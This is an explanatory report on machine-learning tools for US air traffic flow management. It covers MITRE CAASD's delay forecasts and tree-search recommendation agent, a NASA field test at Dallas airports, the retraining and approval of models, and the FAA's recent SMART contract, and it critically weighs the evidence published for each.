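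Even the 38% overstates the network's advantage, because the best model had an easier task. It used live data and forecast only a few hours ahead (four according to the text, two according to the results table), while the others forecast up to 31 hours ahead. With the same data and horizon, the attention network's error was 30% lower than that of autoregression and 18% lower than that of linear regression. The gain over linear regression was real but small, about a third of a flight per 15 minutes. Only the model with live data caught a sudden surge on January 10. Wang and colleagues didn't give live data to the simpler methods, so that model's better results may be due more to the data than to the network.

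### Finding errors in flight tracks

Forecasting models learn from recorded flight tracks, which contain many errors. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (Wang, Lucic and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for finding these errors. All four authors worked at MITRE, including Craig Wanke, CAASD's division chief engineer. MITRE's internal research program funded the work.

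The tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The team trained it on the altitude and speed of ordinary arrivals within 40 nautical miles of the runway. It learned to reconstruct similar tracks but did poorly on unusual ones, so a large reconstruction error marks a track as an anomaly.

In January 2018 the tool flagged about 1,900 of some 20,000 arrival tracks at Las Vegas (9.5%). Helicopters accounted for 42% of those flagged, which is unsurprising because the team had left them out of the training data. Many of the notable cases were faulty records, such as a helicopter track with a gap of more than an hour that probably joined two separate flights. One aircraft at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, seemed to climb to 51,000 feet without leaving a small service area on the airport. Experts thought someone had been testing its transponder, the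 device that reports an aircraft's altitude. The tool is useful for cleaning data, but these results don't show that it could warn of dangerous flights. The team had no labeled set of true anomalies, so it could not measure how many the tool missed.

The same four people then trained autoencoders on helicopter tracks to find helicopters that the records didn't identify (Wang, Lucic and colleagues, 2021, *Helicopter Track Identification with Autoencoder*). In one month at Grand Canyon West, the method found 959 helicopter tracks, while the existing rules found 70. At Phoenix Deer Valley, where 70% of tracks lacked an aircraft type, it found 392 and the rules found 17. It did less well at the other five airports. Small airplanes at Van Nuys and Teterboro fly much like helicopters, and helicopters at Reagan National and Dallas Love Field behave in too many different ways.

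Little is public about CAASD's work on predicting the paths of individual flights. MITRE's *FY22 Achievements in Aerospace and Transportation* lists a "Trajectory Prediction Engine" among nine research projects but gives no method or results.

### Trials in the summer of 2022

CAASD connected its surface congestion and airport delay models to live data and ran them around the clock. In summer 2022 it gave staff at the FAA's Command Center access to the predictions. By then the taxi-time tool made predictions up to two hours ahead. In *Stopping Airport Gridlock in Its Tracks*, an article for MITRE, McCollum reports that users several times responded to an alert by calling air traffic facilities to plan traffic management actions, which could include slowing arrivals.

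Alex Tien, who led the work, said that the predictions made traffic managers more confident that they needed to act quickly. Users found that in most cases the predictions agreed with other tools and with what happened later. CAASD changed the explanations, the display and the alerts in response to users' comments.

The calls show that experienced people took some of the alerts seriously enough to act on them, which laboratory scores can't show, but they don't establish that the alerts reduced delay. MITRE's accounts don't give the number of alerts, the number that were false or what happened after the calls, and MITRE has published no comparison with similar days on which traffic managers worked without the tool. Its agreement with other tools suggests that the predictions were sensible, but the new tool added less if traffic managers could already see the problem elsewhere.

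*Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes a NASA field test that compared machine learning with NASA's existing system at Dallas/Fort Worth and Dallas Love Field from April 29 to September 16, 2022. The existing system relied on a hand-built map of gates, taxiways and runways and on rules about local practice, while the new one learned from past traffic. Both made predictions for the same flights, about 255,000 arrivals and departures at Dallas/Fort Worth and 82,000 at Love Field.

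| Prediction | Existing system | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Departure runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | 94.2% correct | 93.2% correct |
| Arrival runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | 56.4% correct | 63.0% correct |
| Landing time within 2 minutes, Dallas/Fort Worth | 66.1% of flights | 78.9% of flights |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Dallas/Fort Worth | 62.5% of flights | 63.7% of flights |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Love Field | 57.9% of flights | 73.8% of flights |

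The first row understates how well machine learning did, because the existing system took departure runways from the controllers' own plan. Adding a minute to the old landing-time predictions could have achieved much of the improvement in them. The existing system expected aircraft to land 1.29 minutes too early on average, and the new one cut this to 0.29 minutes, but the spread of the errors shrank only from 1.87 to 1.74 minutes.

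The main advantage is that nobody has to build and maintain a detailed map and set of rules for every airport. NASA's results can't be compared with CAASD's 80% because NASA made predictions for individual flights, while CAASD predicted an airport average. NASA also measured accuracy, not whether delays fell. But its results show exactly where the new system did better and by how much, unlike the public accounts of the Command Center trial.

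### Retraining and approval

In 2022 the United States sent the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, a paper on keeping machine learning models up to date. *Predictive Analytics for Traffic Flow Management* uses CAASD's surface and delay models as examples. It argues that models need frequent updates and are not sustainable without machine learning operations (MLOps), the repeated monitoring, retraining and redeployment of models in use. MLOps requires computing power, software, rules for handling data, and staff who can work out why a model's performance has declined.

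In NASA's field test, monitoring software compared each model's live accuracy with its accuracy in training, and sorted predictions by whether the inputs had been correct. In one sample of 96 departure runway predictions, the model was right 87.9% of the time when all its inputs were correct and 81.5% of the time when at least one was wrong. Engineers can use these figures to decide whether to retrain the model or fix the data feeding it.

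CAASD's plan for 2023 was for an FAA organization to host the models with "continuous model re-training and deployment". For aircraft, the FAA's principle is that each retrained model needs assurance again. If the FAA applies this principle to ground systems, the need to approve each new version will conflict with frequent retraining. The ICAO paper discusses legal, ethical and security rules, but not how anyone would approve each new version.

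The FAA could approve the retraining procedure in advance. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, such as catching at least 80% of congested periods with no more than a set number of false alerts, and the old version would stay available as a fallback. That seems proportionate for a tool whose mistakes mostly waste time. However, a test on the latest few months might include only a handful of bad storms, so there would be the least evidence for the days when traffic managers need the tool most.

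In NASA's system, one model predicts which way the airport is operating, another uses that prediction to predict runways, and others use the predicted runways to predict taxi and landing times. Retraining the first model changes the inputs to all the others, so testing it alone is not enough. The ICAO paper warns that a failure in one automated system could spread to others connected to it.

### What became of the tools

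Pacer got furthest, and CAASD licensed its functions in fiscal year 2022 to one company that provides apps for pilots. MITRE planned to work with the FAA from 2024 to 2026 to determine how the agency could validate, buy and run tools like the congestion and delay models.

Nothing public shows that the FAA has put either model into service. The air traffic operations chapter of MITRE's *Center for Integrated Transportation FY23 Annual Report* features a system for checking the quality of FAA data and omits the forecasts, which the previous year's chapter had included. The FY23 report is much shorter, so the omission proves little. A later Aerospace America list of CAASD's efficiency work includes better scheduling in busy corridors but no taxi-out tool. The FAA has meanwhile turned to vendors for SMART, a project that is also meant to predict traffic flows.

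## Recommending how to manage traffic flow

When congestion is forecast, a traffic manager must decide how to respond. CAASD's flow management agent, a program that chooses actions to maximize a score, recommends what to do. In the 2021 study by Taylor and colleagues, the agent manages arrivals at Atlanta. Every hour, it chooses whether to start, change or cancel a ground delay program, and whether to meter flights at any of the airport's four arrival points. It makes these choices using only a weather forecast, which may be wrong.

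The agent has more than 74 million possible actions to choose from. A ground delay program can have one of four start times, four durations and five rates, which makes 80 programs, or 81 choices including no program. Each of the four metering points has 30 possible settings, or 31 choices including no metering. These choices combine freely, which gives 81 × 31⁴ possible actions. The agent faces a similar choice an hour later.

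### Searching through possible weather

The agent plans with an ensemble forecast, a set of 26 weather forecasts run with varied settings and meant to cover the range of possible weather. Forecasters issue a new set every six hours. CAASD converted each forecast into capacities for the airport and the metering points. Cloud height and visibility determine how many aircraft the airport can land in 15 minutes, and storms near a metering point can cut that point's capacity by up to half.

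To choose an action, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of possible futures by sampling them. DeepMind's AlphaGo used the same technique to beat champions at the board game Go. At Atlanta it works like this:

1. The agent groups the 26 members by the capacities they predict for the next hour. Members that roughly agree on the airport and all four metering points go into one group, and each group becomes a branch. The agent splits the groups again for each later hour, up to five hours ahead.
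2. It calculates what would happen on every branch if traffic managers took no new action. At the end of each branch, a simulation runs the rest of the day and scores the delays.
3. It samples an action for the current hour. This may be the best one so far, one it has tried before, a combination of the settings that look best at each place separately, or a random choice.
4. It simulates the results on the branches, including actions that could follow in later hours, and passes the scores back to the root of the tree, which represents the present.
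5. After repeating the sampling for an hour, it picks the action with the best expected score. The simulation moves forward using the capacities Atlanta really had, and the agent builds a new tree.

The value of an action is the sum, over all branches, of w × (r + V), where w is the branch's share of the ensemble, r is the score for the coming hour, and V is the best score the agent has found from there onward.

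The V term lets the agent take later decisions into account. In an invented example, half the members predict a storm. A ground delay program has a penalty of 60 if the storm comes and 20 if it misses, an average of 40. Waiting has a penalty of 100 if the storm comes and none if it misses, an average of 50, so the program looks better. But if the agent considers that metering an hour from now would reduce the 100 to 70, the average penalty for waiting falls to 35, which makes waiting the better choice.

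The simulations in steps 2 and 4 assume that nobody intervenes after the part of the day the tree covers. This makes any future in which a traffic manager would step in later look worse than it would be. Taylor and colleagues give this as one reason to replace the simulated endings with learned estimates.

### Putting a price on delay

CAASD adds up what it calls delay impact over all flights, and the agent's score is the negative of that total. Experts helped decide how much each kind of delay counts. The table gives the delay impact of delaying one flight, calculated from the paper's equations.

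| Length of delay | On the ground | Through metering | Absorbed by controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 28 | 28 | 50 |
| 20 minutes | 45 | 55 | 125 |
| 30 minutes | 65 | 85 | 225 |
| 40 minutes | 85 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 70 minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Controllers can easily absorb a minute of delay by slowing or turning an aircraft, so a very short delay carries the smallest penalty when they handle it. A 20-minute delay carries nearly three times the penalty with controllers as on the ground. Above 30 minutes, the penalty rises sharply because the aircraft may have to divert. One flight that controllers delay by 31 minutes counts as much as 24 flights that they delay by 20 minutes each.

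These numbers are judgments, and the agent optimizes for exactly what they reward. The penalties are flat, so a two-hour delay adds no larger penalty than a 35-minute one. When some flights are bound to exceed the limit, the agent gains nothing by keeping their delays short. The 2021 paper is also inconsistent about long ground delays. Its text describes them as free of any large penalty, but its equation sets a penalty of 1,000 for any over an hour. The score weights every flight equally, whether it carries 50 passengers or 300, and doesn't account for how delay is distributed among airlines. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge more generally that recommendations won't help the people running the operation if the objective doesn't reflect their priorities.

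### Three months of 2019

CAASD tested the agent on every day of June, October and December 2019. The agent planned with the forecasts issued at the time, and the simulation used the capacities that the observed weather would have allowed. For comparison, the team also ran the search with perfect knowledge of those capacities.

On June 10, nearly all the forecasts predicted less capacity than Atlanta turned out to have, so the agent started a ground delay program. It later revised the program to let more flights in. With perfect foresight, it would have used only metering. Total delay was higher than it needed to be, but the delay impact was much closer to the perfect-foresight result, because ground delay adds little to the impact.

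On June 8, the forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. Actual capacity fell below all 26 of them for several periods, at more than one place. With perfect foresight, the agent would have combined a ground delay program with metering at all four points, starting three hours into the day. Because it planned only against the 26 forecasts, it didn't detect the need for a ground delay program until it was too late to hold flights on the ground. It could only meter, and controllers had to handle much of the excess traffic.

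The only other day with a very high delay impact was June 22, at 156,155, equivalent to about 52 flights over the controllers' half-hour limit. Perfect foresight would have reduced this only to 140,356, so better forecasts would have made little difference to this agent. Tree search doesn't guarantee the best plan, so a better search might have gone below 140,356, although the 2021 paper treats the perfect-foresight result as the lowest achievable.

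Average airport utilization stayed above 95% every day, which the team took as a sign that the agent was not holding back too many flights. But this is a weak test, because the daily average can stay high despite hours of low utilization. The measure divides the number of landings in each 15 minutes by the number originally scheduled or the airport's capacity, whichever is lower, and then averages over the day. An 18-hour day with four hours at 80% and the rest at 100% would still average more than 95%. Delayed flights that land in a later quiet period can also push that period's score above 100%, which raises the average.

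### Learning from past days

The 2021 agent did not learn from one day to the next. CAASD changed this in *Designing Traffic Management Strategies using Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, which Taylor, Vargo, Bromberg and Manderfield presented at an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference in June 2022. *Teaching Artificial Intelligence Good Air Traffic Flow Management* (Taylor, Vargo and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the 2022 version and builds on it.

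The newer agent uses expert iteration, a method in which the results of a slow search are used to train a fast neural network. Tree search finds good actions for past days, and the network learns to predict which actions the search will favor in a given situation. The network then guides later searches toward promising actions, which produces better training examples. CAASD trained the agent on about five years of data from Atlanta. In live use, the agent still builds a tree every hour, but it spends less of the hour on poor options.

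CAASD also stopped treating the 26 forecasts as equally likely. The agent now compares each one with the capacities of the past several hours and gives more weight to those that have been right. In 2021 the team had considered training a network to correct the forecasts, but worried that the corrected weather might be physically impossible. Reweighting avoids this because it leaves every forecast as the weather model produced it. Reweighting can't fully solve the problem of June 8, however, since it can only favor the least wrong of the 26.

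According to the 2023 paper, the learned policy and the reweighting together helped the agent cope with uncertain forecasts, but the paper gives no figures for the improvement. The agent can learn only from weather that occurred, whereas a program that learns Go can play itself millions of times and practice the positions it handles badly. The 2021 paper warned that severe days, when traffic managers most need help, are rare in the records. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the 2023 paper doesn't describe how the data were divided between training and testing. The test days fall in the last seven months of a data set that covers 2015 to 2019, and the paper calls them validation days, which suggests that the team left them out of training.

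### Making the advice steadier

The agent could make a new recommendation every hour, and often did. On June 8, it started a ground delay program at 8 a.m., lowered the arrival rate at 9, raised it sharply at 10 and lowered it again at 11, to just above the initial rate. Each change would have given airlines new departure times and traffic managers more work. CAASD's experts wanted a plan that changed gradually, and Taylor and colleagues argue that erratic advice would reduce trust in the tool and make people less likely to adopt it.

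The agent's design did little to encourage consistent recommendations. Its score included no penalty for changing a plan, and it accepted any improvement, however small. For 55% of the changes it recommended, the predicted gain over waiting was less than 3.2%.

For the 2023 study, CAASD ran the same 92 days under three sets of rules:

- **No constraints.** The agent could do anything on its menu, which had grown to more than 40 billion combinations.
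- **Limited changes.** The agent could change a ground delay rate by at most 25% and a metering rate by at most 15%. After a ground delay program ended, it had to wait four hours to start another. For metering at the same point, the wait was two hours.
- **Limited changes and a freeze.** The agent also could not alter a ground delay program within two hours of starting or last changing it.

The team ran each version with and without a threshold. With the threshold, the agent kept its current plan unless the expected improvement from changing it was at least 1%. The table shows how often the ground delay rate reversed direction on days with a ground delay program, with the daily average in brackets.

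| Rules | No threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 45 on 31 days (1.45) | 37 on 34 days (1.09) |
| Limited changes | 52 on 34 days (1.53) | 49 on 35 days (1.40) |
| Limited changes and a freeze | 16 on 35 days (0.46) | 18 on 35 days (0.51) |

The fall from 1.45 to 0.46 is partly automatic, because an agent that can't change the rate for two hours can't reverse it often. The delay added by keeping the rate steadier matters more, and it was small on most days. On June 8, the rules with the freeze and no threshold had the lowest delay impact of the three sets. Rules can't improve the best possible plan, but they gave the agent fewer plans to search in its hour, so it had a better chance of finding a good one.

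On June 8, the version that combined the threshold with the freeze had the worst delay. The agent ran a short program from 10 a.m. until noon. At noon it decided on a second program, but the four-hour rule prevented it from starting before 4 p.m. June 8 was the day when Atlanta most needed a change of plan, yet this version did well on the study's measure of stability because it made few changes to flights' departure times, and nearly all of them were small.

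One day is weak evidence for choosing between settings, especially since the search involves random sampling and the paper reports one result for each version. Still, the failure on June 8 follows from the rules and would probably recur in similar weather. An exception for sudden losses of capacity seems an obvious fix. Taylor and colleagues would let traffic managers set the threshold, and suggest building a penalty for unwanted changes into the score. Some of the reversals result from a limitation of the agent, which can give a ground delay program only one rate at a time. If capacity is expected to drop at noon and recover at three, the agent has to revise the program to match.

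### How far to trust the agent

These studies show that a computer can search a huge set of plans in an hour and find some that look sensible under uncertain weather, but not that it would do better than today's traffic managers. Neither compares the agent with what traffic managers did at Atlanta on the same days, or even with doing nothing. The comparison with perfect foresight shows only how much the agent lost through bad forecasts. CAASD could have run the real ground delay programs through the same simulation, which would also have shown whether the agent was unusual in recommending a program on about one day in three.

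The simulation is much simpler than real traffic. Flights queue at one of four arrival points and then at the airport. The airport's capacity depends only on cloud height and visibility. The simulation uses rates for a single runway layout, so a wind shift that would force a change of runways has no effect. The agent can't reroute a flight to a clearer arrival point or limit a ground delay program to nearby airports. It also manages Atlanta alone, while a real program there affects the airports where the flights originate. Neither study shows how well the method would work at an airport like LaGuardia, where the taxiways can fill up.

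CAASD consulted experts about what makes a good plan, but no traffic managers used the agent in either study, so its effect on their trust is still unknown. The FAA has since published *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which covers software that raises alerts, helps diagnose faults or recommends plans. It is meant for the program managers who buy such software as well as the engineers who build it, and it counts traffic flow management among the "safety critical operations" the software supports, whereas CAASD's 2021 paper did not. The project's record, the Transportation Research Board's *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, lists evaluation alongside design and integration. CAASD's work on stability is a serious attempt at design. Evaluation would need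 traffic managers to work through bad days with and without the agent, including days like June 8 when its advice is poor.

Users would also need to see why the agent recommends an action. CAASD produced heatmaps for its taxi-time model, but neither study of the agent describes a way to explain its recommendations to users. The tree should make them fairly easy to explain, because it already contains the futures that the agent considered. A display could show that a ground delay program is the better choice under 20 of the 26 forecasts, but that the other six have matched the morning's weather better.

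MITRE's report for fiscal year 2022 lists "AI-Enabled Traffic Flow Management" among its experimental work for the FAA. CAASD seems to have published no study of the agent since 2023.

### What the FAA has bought

The FAA now uses an AI tool called SMART to recommend traffic flow measures. Air Space Intelligence won the contract after competing with Palantir and Thales, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) valued the contract at $875 million over 12 years.

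The contract covers two systems. Flow Management Data and Services is to replace the Command Center's aging traffic flow software over five years, as described on the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* page. Managers will use it to reroute flights around storms, among other things. SMART, which coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart, is an addition to that system, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announcement. Neither that announcement nor the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, mentions a role for MITRE or CAASD, though CAASD may still advise the agency on SMART as part of its usual work.

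The Washington rollout began on September 21, 2026, and on November 10 the FAA said it was extending SMART to all 22 centers that control traffic between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington analyze the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them.

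Several people can therefore stop a bad recommendation. But review by three offices delays action, and each revision has to go through them again. The FAA says in its fact sheet that SMART "continuously updates" its planning recommendations. CAASD had to restrain this behavior in its own agent, and the FAA has not published how often SMART's advice changes or what limits apply. It also hasn't disclosed what kind of AI produces the recommendations, so CAASD's results can't be used to judge them.

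The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is three to four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flight time. The FAA's figures, as Ryan reports them, include no baseline or count of recommendations that local managers rejected. They also cover seven weeks of autumn, so they are little evidence of how SMART performs during summer thunderstorms.

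On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion on day 50 of the evaluation, if the 90 days began at launch. Its statement did not address the questions about testing and training.
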